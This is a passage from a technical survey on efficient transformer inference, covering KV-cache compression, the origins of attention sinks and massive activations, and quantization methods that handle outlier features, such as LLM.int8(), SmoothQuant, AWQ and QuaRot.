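Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, compared the two approaches more evenly by measuring how small each method could make the cache, summed over the whole run, while keeping 90% of the original performance. This measure penalizes SnapKV and similar methods, which need the whole cache in memory until they have read the entire prompt, so they adapted those methods to evict tokens while reading. They also modified DuoAttention, replacing its passkeys with ordinary long texts and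 choosing the heads by training on next-token prediction. The resulting method, PruLong, needed a 12% smaller cache than earlier methods on recall tasks. PyramidKV, a token-ranking method, did best at learning from examples in the prompt and answering from supplied documents.

Token ranking also does well on long chains of reasoning. According to *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), H2O and a variant of SnapKV sometimes beat the full cache on reasoning models. However, small caches could make the models produce longer reasoning, which offsets some of the saving.

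### Caches that are smaller by design

Developers can also build a smaller cache into the model before training it. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a short vector from which the model reconstructs keys and values. These designs apply to every token and don't require deciding what to discard, but adding them to a finished model means retraining it.

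Few studies directly compare trained designs with the eviction methods, and Bhaskar and colleagues leave trained designs to future work. The DuoAttention results allow a rough comparison. Llama-2-7B stores keys and values for 32 heads per layer, while Llama-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, stores them for 8. Grouping alone makes the cache four times smaller, about the same reduction DuoAttention achieves on Llama-2-7B. The grouped cache is harder to compress further: DuoAttention had to keep half of Llama-3-8B's cache to preserve accuracy, and its memory saving fell to at most 1.67×.

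This is partly because a group can drop its cache only if none of its heads needs it. If 15% of heads were retrieval heads, randomly distributed among groups of four, about 48% of the groups would contain at least one.

In the *SCBench* tests, a model that mixes a few attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state performed strongly with less memory, while the token-dropping methods lost accuracy sharply once they cut the cache to a quarter of its size. These were different models, so the gap is not all due to the cache design, and the tests did not include DuoAttention or RazorAttention. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) find in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that leading open models still look up earlier tokens explicitly.

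### What the methods owe to interpretability

RazorAttention directly applies an interpretability finding. Tang and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work on induction heads, cite Wu's study as confirmation for long texts, and pick the heads by their induction scores, so the method depends on the finding.

DuoAttention also uses interpretability findings directly, although it drops Wu's score. Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu worked on both DuoAttention and the retrieval-head study, and Xiao had led the work on attention sinks. The method relies on the findings that only a minority of heads need the distant text and that the rest can work with sinks and recent tokens. If most heads needed the distant text, the gates would identify few whose cache could be cut, and the method would save little memory.

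Head-specific caches would probably have been developed even without the discovery of retrieval heads. The 2023 method FastGen, which came half a year before Wu's study, sorted heads by their attention patterns and gave each type its own caching rule. It was also based on looking inside the model, but it didn't need the concept of a retrieval head. In the DuoAttention team's tests on Llama-3-8B, it scored much lower than DuoAttention, averaging 32.82 against 40.01, though the team had to use a community reimplementation of FastGen.

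H2O and SnapKV are harder to classify. Both methods are based on measurements of attention inside trained models, which makes them direct uses of interpretability in the broad sense. They don't count in the narrow sense, because they need no account of what any head computes. H2O's running total is a simple statistic, much like the counts that ordinary computer caches keep of how often a program uses each file. One step of SnapKV does draw on a mechanism. It keeps the neighbours of each selected token because, Li and colleagues argue, induction heads copy the rest of a passage once the model has found its start. Without the neighbours, they say, a model might retrieve a phone number's country code and invent the rest. This step counts as stated inspiration rather than direct use, because keeping neighbours would help whichever heads did the copying.

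*RedKnot* (2026) builds on the split in a serving system for text that recurs after different openings, such as a document that many users ask about. In three models, only 3.2% to 16.6% of the cached heads changed much with the opening, so the system recomputes mainly those and reuses the rest. Methods that give every head its own budget don't fit existing serving software, which expects the heads in a layer to hold the same number of tokens. *KVCompose* (2025) finds such methods more accurate but impractical to deploy without a lot of engineering, and tests them only in simulation. DuoAttention reduces the problem by using two caches per layer, one for each type of head.

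## Why attention sinks and massive activations form

StreamingLLM and the head-splitting methods keep the first few tokens because heads attend to them, and these methods work regardless of why the heads do so. The reason matters when training a model without sinks, because a sink that serves a useful function has to be replaced by something else. Part of the explanation is a handful of extremely large activations in the residual stream, at the same tokens that become sinks.

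### A few enormous numbers

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream of open models while the models processed short sentences. Halfway through Llama-2-7B, the median activation had a magnitude of about 0.2 and the largest about 2,600. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. At most four of the 40,000 activations they recorded for a sentence met this definition. In Llama-2-70B, the largest activation exceeded 15,000.

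The location of massive activations hardly changes from one input to the next. In Llama-2-7B they are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. In Llama-2-13B they are in two other dimensions and only on the first token, while models such as Mistral-7B also have them on words like "and" and "of". In Llama-2-7B they appear abruptly in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then shrink. Outlier features, which make it harder to store models in few bits, differ from massive activations in being large across many tokens. The researchers found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

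To test whether the model uses its massive activations, the researchers changed them only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. Setting them to zero raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The later layers therefore depend on a large constant that carries almost no information about the text.

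Some models may not need massive activations. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds* cites a 2025 study in which suppressing them did not harm every model.

### How large numbers attract attention

From layer 3 onwards, right after massive activations appear, attention in Llama-2-7B concentrates on the tokens that have them. Normalization links the activations to this attention pattern. As in the earlier example of (1, 1, 1, 100), RMSNorm shrinks all but the huge values to nearly zero, so a token with massive activations enters the attention block as nearly the same vector whatever the word. Its key is then nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

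Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined this match between the first token's key and the other tokens' queries in Llama-3-8B. The key has a smaller norm than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which produces the high attention score. The first token's value also has a small norm, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

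Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, but none do when the input is a single token repeated. With rotary embeddings, identical tokens have identical vectors at every layer, so all of them carry massive activations and attention spreads among them. In GPT-2 XL, which learns a separate vector for each position, 62% of heads still have a sink on repeated tokens.

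Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks by stopping the feed-forward block in the first layer of Llama-3-8B from writing to the start token. The massive activations did not form, and the share of heads with a sink fell from its usual 85–100% to zero.

### Sinks during training

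Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million weights, on five billion tokens. Sinks emerged between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and did not appear when the researchers used much less training data. A sink's position depends on the training text. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token.

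They then gave each attention head in some models an extra key and value that belonged to no token and that every token could attend to. Sun, Chen and colleagues had introduced this design by training a small GPT-2 with it. Their model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations, whereas a model with an added sink token at the start of the text still developed them.

Gu and colleagues separated the key from the value. They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between zero and one independently of the others.

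| Attention in the trained model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Validation loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key and value | 0.04% | 72.76% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra key with a value of zero | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, constant added to the output | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.24% | – | 3.74 |
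| Sigmoid, no rescaling | 0.44% | – | 3.70 |

For the last row, the researchers rescaled the weights after training to make the sink measure comparable. They repeated the comparison of softmax and the unscaled sigmoid in models with one billion parameters. With the sigmoid, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.11% to 2.46% and the model had no massive activations, but its loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07.

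### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is forced allocation. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so even an idle head must put its weight somewhere. The two sigmoid rows are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in whether the weights must sum to one, and sinks appear only when they must. Forced allocation doesn't explain why so many heads are idle.

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that sinks provide a bias, a constant that a head adds to its output whatever the input. They found that the part of Llama-2-7B's attention output that comes from sink tokens was nearly identical for every token and similar across texts. On this account, a model learns massive activations because standard attention has no built-in constant.

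The table is evidence against the idea that the model needs the constant itself. An extra key with a value of zero adds nothing to the output, yet it draws as much attention as one with a learned value, and the model performs equally well. Adding a constant directly to the output leaves the sinks in place. Gu and colleagues also gave the extra key a fixed, nonzero value. When they made that value 20 times longer, only 1.51% of heads used the extra key as their sink, and 25.88% had gone back to the first token. Heads apparently use sinks that add as little as possible. The bias account can therefore still apply only to a bias on the keys, which is hard to distinguish from forced allocation.

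Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, try to explain why idle heads are useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart, which the researchers call over-mixing. They derive a limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another at the last layer. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path that information can take between the two tokens, then add up the results for all paths. If every head puts 80% of its attention on a sink, the weights on the other tokens shrink to about a fifth, and the contribution of a path with three hops to about 1/125.

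Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start token. But Gemma was trained with that token, so removing it damages the model in much the same way as evicting the sink from a cache. The test is therefore better evidence of what the sink does in a trained model than of why training produced it. A first-layer head in the same model is more direct evidence of an idle state. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, whose value vector has the smallest norm.

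Over-mixing should get worse in larger models and longer texts, so both should strengthen sinks. Barbero and colleagues report this pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and in their own training runs, and they report that 80% of heads in the 405-billion-weight Llama model form strong sinks. But Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that Pythia was the only one in which larger models clearly had more sinks. In a 2026 experiment described below, raising the maximum training length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also hardly changed the share of heads with sinks.

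Forced allocation has the best experimental support. Over-mixing is compatible with it and would explain why it often helps for heads to be idle, but the over-mixing explanation is less certain.

### Inside the layers

Three studies from 2026 examine how massive activations arise. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trace them to a single layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalization before that layer's feed-forward block has learned scales that enlarge the first token more than the others, and the block then amplifies it further. Sinks appear in the next layer. The researchers used this finding to design a method that masks some of the dimensions entering attention, which weakens the sinks without removing them. It raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 53.77 to 54.32.

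Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain the amplification. The feed-forward block in Llama-style models multiplies two projections of its input with each other, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For a dimension with massive activations, they approximate the output as

output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large number. If h lines up with s twice as strongly, the output is four times as large. The affected dimensions share almost the same s, so they all become large together.

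The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same matrix to it in every text. This aligns the token with s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. Blocks near the end of the model cancel the massive activations by writing values of the opposite sign.

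The formula assumes that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this to be approximately true in only one of six models. They trace massive activations to a single input dimension. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token in one example, while all the others were below 2 in size. When they fed random vectors to the feed-forward block, moving the largest value into dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other dimensions did not. Their analysis also predicts that the activations grow with the square of the value in that dimension, so the two teams disagree more about the trigger than about the amplification.

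GPT-2 is an older design with learned position vectors and a learned query bias, a constant that each head adds to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes the circuit that produces attention sinks in the smallest version of the model.

1. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the position vector of the first token into massive activations in three dimensions.
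2. The key matrices of later heads map those dimensions to a key that points the same way as the head's query bias.
3. Every query contains that bias, so every token gives the first position a high score.

On 300 short texts, the first position received 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the text. That share fell to 25.1% without the query bias, and to 1.7% when the researchers gave the first token the second token's position vector. Erasing the first token's word embedding left the share at 56.1%, so the sink barely depends on the word itself. But models without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks also develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks in different ways, so disabling one component may not prevent sinks, because they can form another way during training.

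### Separating sinks from massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether attention sinks and massive activations depend on each other. They trained Llama-style models with seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
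| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each number | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 numbers per key instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A learned gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Changing the normalization removes most of the magnitude of the massive activations but leaves the sinks. Training only on predictions that have a long context removes most sinks but makes the largest activation ten times larger. The researchers infer that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. A much smaller pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), also found that massive activations can shrink while sinks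 remain. After a change to how layers combine their outputs, the largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the sink's share of attention rose from 0.183 to 0.202.

These results are compatible with the experiment in which Llama-3-8B lost its sinks along with its massive activations. The heads of a finished model have learned to match one particular key and can't adjust when it disappears, but a model that never has massive activations can learn to recognize the first token in some other way. Editing a finished model therefore shows how that model forms sinks, but testing whether massive activations are necessary requires retraining. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the causal effect of massive activations on sinks also depends on the architecture, and that massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one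 layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

During training, attention sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the other way around. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients, the signals used to update the model's weights, all flow back through it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier test of whether these gradients create massive activations. When researchers weakened the gradients flowing through the value vectors, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gates on the attention output also weaken the gradients along this path.

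Later design changes rely on different parts of this work. Register tokens and learned sink biases rely on forced allocation, since they give heads a dedicated place to put spare attention. Gated attention relies on the idea that heads use sinks as a makeshift way to switch off, which an explicit gate can replace. Extra normalization, which makes activations easier to store in few bits, relies only on the finding that massive activations can be removed without removing sinks. None of these designs depends on the over-mixing account. If that account is true, though, a design that removes sinks without giving heads another way to stay idle should do worse as models get deeper.

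## Storing and running models in eight bits or fewer: outlier features

Very large activations also cause trouble when engineers quantize a model, which means storing its numbers or computing with them in fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, take up 350 GB. Quantizing them to 8 bits halves this, and quantizing to 4 bits halves it again.

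Engineers can quantize only the weights, which saves memory, or both the weights and the activations, which also lets the chip multiply small integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Weights are fairly easy to quantize, but activations are much harder, mainly because of outlier features, a few dimensions of the hidden state whose values are far larger than the rest across many tokens.

### Scale, rounding and clipping

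Linear quantization stores a group of numbers as integers that share one scale. For 8 bits, the simplest version turns a number x into an integer q as follows, where s is the scale:

q = clip(round(x / s), −127, 127)

The software multiplies q by s to recover the number. It usually sets s to the largest magnitude in the group divided by 127, so that no number needs clipping.

Suppose all the values in a group lie between −1 and 1. The scale is 1/127, or about 0.008, and a value of 0.30 is stored as 38, which converts back to 0.299. If one value in the group is 60, the scale rises to 60/127, or about 0.47. Every value between −0.236 and 0.236 now rounds to zero, and the others between −1 and 1 round to ±0.47 or ±0.94. Most activations are close to zero, so most of them are lost. The engineer could keep the small scale and clip the outlier, but that would change 60 to 1.

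Giving each dimension its own scale handles outlier features but is slow on the hardware. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix means adding up products across dimensions. With one scale, the chip can add integers and multiply by the scale once at the end, but with separate scales it must rescale every product before adding. Giving each token its own scale takes little extra computation but doesn't help, because outlier features are large in nearly every token. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested both approaches on OPT-66B, which averaged 69.5% on four tests at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, it averaged 32.9% with one scale per token and 69.4% with one scale per dimension.

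### How researchers found the outliers

Two teams found outlier features in BERT in 2021, for different reasons. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, were studying how much of a model can be removed. They examined the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer and counted a dimension as an outlier if its learned scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In the standard BERT model, 2 of the 768 dimensions, numbers 308 and 381, met this definition.

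They then set the scale and shift of these two dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changed only 48 numbers. The model's loss at guessing hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, which raised its perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Zeroing 48 random numbers of the same kind raised the loss only to 2.31.

The model can also learn to do without these dimensions. Zeroing them before fine-tuning BERT to judge sentence similarity lowered its score by 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 points when they were zeroed after fine-tuning.

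*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) came from engineers at the chip company Qualcomm who wanted to run BERT in 8 bits. Using 8 bits for both weights and activations lowered BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 83.06 to 71.03. With 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, the average was 83.23, so the loss came from quantizing the activations. The engineers then left one type of activation at a time unquantized. On one of the GLUE tests, the score rose from 42.67 to 82.56 when they left the residual stream after the feed-forward blocks unquantized.

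The residual stream had outliers in a few fixed dimensions, linked to the separator tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues traced these into the next layer, where the outliers caused some heads to attend mostly to separators. This was an early observation of the link between large activations and attention sinks, two years before attention sinks were named.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied how outliers change with model size in models of up to 13 billion weights. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its values reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In small models, outliers appear in some layers for some texts. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of affected layers jumps from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-weight model, a text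 of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six dimensions.

Ordinary 8-bit quantization starts to fail at about the same model size. But the share of layers with outliers changed gradually when the researchers plotted it against perplexity instead of size, so they suspect that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text rather than on its number of weights. Xiao and colleagues also report that Llama models have milder outliers than OPT models.

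Dettmers and colleagues also found that setting the few outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and cut the average of each head's largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by about 0.1%. Quantization therefore has to represent the outliers accurately without losing precision in the other values.

### Computing the outliers separately

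Dettmers and colleagues' method, LLM.int8(), handles the outliers with more precise arithmetic. For each matrix multiplication, it works as follows.

1. Find every dimension of the input that contains a value with a magnitude above 6.
2. Multiply those dimensions by their weights in 16 bits.
3. Multiply all the other dimensions in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token and each column of the weight matrix.
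4. Add the two results.

If O is the set of outlier dimensions, the output is approximately

Σ(h in O) XₕWₕ + S · Σ(h not in O) X̂ₕŴₕ

where Xₕ and Wₕ are the activations and weights of dimension h, the hats mark 8-bit integers, and S converts the integer result back to ordinary numbers.

The set O of outlier features never had more than seven members in models of up to 13 billion weights, so the 16-bit part adds only about 0.1% to memory use. At 13 billion weights, perplexity was 12.45 both at full precision and with LLM.int8(), but 19.08 with ordinary 8-bit quantization. With ordinary quantization, the larger model therefore did worse than the 6.7-billion-weight model, which had a perplexity of 14.59.

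LLM.int8() can be slow because the chip has to split every input and switch between two kinds of arithmetic. Dettmers and colleagues report that it is about twice as fast as 16-bit computation on matrices the size of those in a 175-billion-weight model but can be slower on small models. Xiao and colleagues timed models of up to 30 billion weights and found it slower than 16-bit computation in most cases.

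### Moving the difficulty into the weights

SmoothQuant avoids the split by rescaling. It divides each dimension j of the activations by a number sⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by the same number. The product doesn't change:

XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) · W)

The engineers choose

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

where α sets how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. For OPT models they use 0.5.

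Suppose an outlier dimension has activations that reach 64, an ordinary one has activations that reach 1, and both have weights of up to 0.25. For the outlier dimension, s is 8/0.5 = 16, so dividing its activations by s and multiplying its weights by s makes both reach 4. For the ordinary dimension, s is 1/0.5 = 2, and both reach 0.5. The activation ranges now differ by a factor of 8 instead of 64, but the weight ranges, which were equal, also differ by a factor of 8. With 8 bits, the ordinary dimension's activations can use about 256/8 = 32 levels, up from 4.

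The method estimates the activation ranges once, from 512 sample sentences, and merges the factors into existing weights where possible. The fixed factors work only because the outliers stay in the same dimensions from token to token.

The table compares the methods on OPT models, using Xiao and colleagues' measurements. Accuracy is averaged over seven tests, and latency is the time to process four texts of 256 tokens each.

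| Method | OPT-175B accuracy | OPT-175B perplexity | OPT-30B latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 66.9% | 10.99 | 343 ms |
| Ordinary 8-bit quantization | 35.5% | 93,080 | – |
| LLM.int8() | 66.7% | 11.10 | 388 ms |
| SmoothQuant, fastest setting | 66.8% | 11.17 | 228 ms |

LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant both preserve nearly all the accuracy, but only SmoothQuant saves time here. With SmoothQuant, a model with 530 billion weights also ran on 8 graphics cards instead of 16 at about the same speed. LLM.int8() is easier to use, since it finds the outliers while the model runs and needs neither sample texts nor a choice of α. SmoothQuant fails if α is badly chosen. On OPT-175B, values below 0.4 left the activations hard to quantize, and values above 0.6 left the weights hard to quantize.

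### Protecting the weights that meet large activations

When a laptop or phone generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. The chip must read all of them for every token, so engineers in this setting shrink the weights to 4 bits and leave the activations at 16. Outliers then no longer make the other activations round more coarsely, but they still matter because each weight's rounding error is multiplied by an activation. An error of 0.01 changes the output by 0.6 if the activation is 60, and by 0.005 if it is 0.5.

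*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested which weights need to stay in higher precision. Quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. The paper then kept 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply one input dimension. Perplexity was 24.23 when these channels were chosen at random, 22.37 when they were the ones with the largest weights, and 11.39 when they were the ones that multiply the largest activations.

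Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ uses the same exchange as SmoothQuant, multiplying selected weights by s and dividing their activations by s. The output error of a weight w is roughly

Δ · r · x / s

where Δ is the step between neighbouring quantized values, r is the rounding error in steps and x is the activation. Doubling a few weights usually leaves Δ alone, because Δ depends on the largest weight in a group of 128. The error therefore halves. On OPT-6.7B, doubling the important 1% of channels reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Quadrupling them gave a slightly worse 12.36, because in 21.2% of cases the enlarged weights raised Δ, and with it the errors of their neighbours.

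AWQ therefore compromises by setting each channel's factor to its average activation magnitude raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries 20 powers and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on a small sample of text. On OPT-6.7B, this gave a perplexity of 11.39, as good as keeping the 1% of channels in 16 bits.

The gain is smaller on Llama 2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and includes the better of the two variants of GPTQ, an alternative method that adjusts the weights to compensate for rounding errors.

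| Weights | Llama-2-7B, 4 bits | Llama-2-7B, 3 bits | Llama-2-70B, 4 bits | Llama-2-70B, 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain rounding | 5.73 | 6.66 | 3.46 | 3.98 |
| GPTQ | 5.63 | 6.42 | 3.42 | 3.86 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 | 3.41 | 3.74 |

At 16 bits, the perplexities are 5.47 and 3.32. At 4 bits, AWQ halves the increase in perplexity that plain rounding causes in the smaller model, but that increase was already small. AWQ also needs fewer sample texts than GPTQ. On OPT-6.7B, it did better with 16 sequences than GPTQ did with 192.

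Combined with the team's own software, 4-bit weights made models run 3.2 to 3.3 times faster on average than a standard 16-bit implementation. Most of that gain comes from having less data to read, which would be true of any 4-bit method. AWQ's selection of weights contributes by preserving accuracy.

### Super weights

In some models, a few individual weights matter far more than the 1% that AWQ protects. Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single one of these weights, which they named "super weights", could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. The weights are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block and help to create massive activations. In a 2026 study of how those activations arise, Sun and colleagues found unusually large entries in the same matrix, exactly where the block amplifies its input most, and noted that this agrees with Yu's observations.

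Clipping a super weight during quantization may break the model, but keeping it can stretch the scale used for the other weights in its group. Storing it separately at full precision solves both problems and takes almost no extra memory.

A model can depend on a super weight that is of little use for teaching it something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest super weights and froze the rest of the model. This selective training failed, even when it included each super weight's eight neighbours in the matrix.

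### Rotating the outliers away

Scaling does not work well for activations in 4 bits. In the SmoothQuant example, the ordinary dimension had 32 of the 256 levels, but 4 bits allow only 16 levels, so it would get two. According to *DFRot* (2024), scaling only moves the outliers from the activations to the weights, and when they are very large, no balance between the two works well.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, spread the outliers across all dimensions instead. If Q is a rotation, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

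XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The software can therefore rotate the activations and apply the opposite rotation to the weights without changing the result. QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign. In four dimensions, such a matrix can turn (60, 0, 0, 0) into (30, 30, 30, 30). In 4,096 dimensions, it turns a single value of 60 into 4,096 values of about 0.94 in size. The vector's length stays the same, so RMSNorm gives the same result once the software has moved its learned scales into the weights.

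For the residual stream, QuaRot applies the rotation to the weights in advance, which adds no computation when the model runs. A rotation can't pass through the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block, so QuaRot also adds some rotations at run time, equivalent to one and a half per layer. These take little computation because the structure of a Hadamard matrix reduces the work to about d·log₂d operations for d dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is about 49,000 operations, compared with 16.8 million for an ordinary matrix of that size.

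QuaRot works without identifying which dimensions contain outliers. When it put Llama-2-70B's weights, activations and key-value cache all in 4 bits, the model's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and it kept 99% of its accuracy on tests without examples in the prompt. The model processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster and used 3.89 times less memory while generating. At 6 and 8 bits, QuaRot reports no loss on Llama 2 models, even with plain rounding and no sample texts.

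SpinQuant and a later method, OSTQuant, learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. *SpinQuant* (2024) reports average scores on eight tests for a model with 70 billion weights. With 4-bit weights and activations and a 16-bit cache, SpinQuant scored 71.0 and GPTQ scored 35.5. Without the extra rotations inside the blocks, SpinQuant scored only 61.0. The gaps were much smaller with 8-bit activations and a 4-bit weight format: SpinQuant scored 72.7, GPTQ 71.6 and SmoothQuant 70.5.

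The choice therefore depends mostly on the hardware and on which numbers must be stored in fewer bits. AWQ suits a device that serves one user and spends most of its time reading weights. SmoothQuant suits a server with fast 8-bit integer arithmetic, and LLM.int8() suits someone who wants to fit a model in memory without any preparation. Rotation is worth its extra complexity when the activations or the cache must also go down to 4 bits.

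### Preventing outliers

All these methods handle outliers that the model already produces. Two others use the link between outliers and attention sinks to prevent outliers in the text itself.

CushionCache adds a prefix, stored as precomputed keys and values, in front of the text. Attention heads send their spare attention to this prefix, so no token in the text has to become a sink. In trained Llama models, massive activations form on the sink tokens, so moving the sink into the prefix lets the later tokens pass through the quantized layers without extreme values. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced activation outliers to 1–2% of their former size, according to *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024).

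*Quantizable Transformers* (2023), from Qualcomm, changes the model before training. It traces the outliers to attention heads that learn to contribute nothing. Such a head needs attention weights of exactly zero, which softmax can't produce, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart, and this creates outliers elsewhere in the network.

One of the two remedies is a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside:

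w′ = clip((ζ − γ) · w + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1.1 and γ = −0.1, a weight of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to zero, so the head gets an exact zero from a moderate score. The other remedy is gated attention, which lets a head switch itself off. The Qualcomm researchers trained BERT, OPT and image models with these changes. The outliers were much smaller, and accuracy matched or sometimes exceeded that of the standard design. The researchers could then quantize all activations to 8 bits without special treatment. Developers have to make these changes before training, so existing models can't benefit.

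### The sink bias and 4-bit weights in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with 4-bit weights, have a built-in substitute for the attention sink. Each head has a learned number in its softmax that lets it put attention somewhere other than on a token. MIT HAN Lab speculates that this number may be part of the reason the models tolerate 4-bit weights, though OpenAI does not claim this in its model card.

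The idea is plausible because a head that has somewhere else to put its attention has less need of a sink token, and smaller activations would amplify the rounding errors in the weights less. In small models, giving heads an extra key and value removed massive activations, though OpenAI's bias is simpler and adds no value vector.

But outliers mainly harm the quantization of activations, whereas the gpt-oss format compresses the weights. Llama-2-7B has strong sinks and massive activations and no such bias, yet plain 4-bit rounding of its weights raises its perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.73. OpenAI also ran the later stages of training with most of the weights already in the 4-bit format, so the models could adapt to it. This probably does more than the bias to explain why they work well in 4 bits. A proper test would be to train two versions of a model, with and without the bias, and compare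 how much performance each loses in 4 bits.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AWQ was still a common choice for shrinking finished models in 2025. Lin and colleagues list Hugging Face's Transformers, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and several cloud services among its adopters. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), a study of code-writing models, used AWQ because it works at 4 bits or fewer, scored better than GPTQ on a programming test and runs faster. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) used it on a small circuit board that reads 19.2 GB per second from memory. A model with a billion weights takes up 2 GB at 16 bits, so such a board could generate at most about 10 tokens per second, compared with about 38 at 4 bits.

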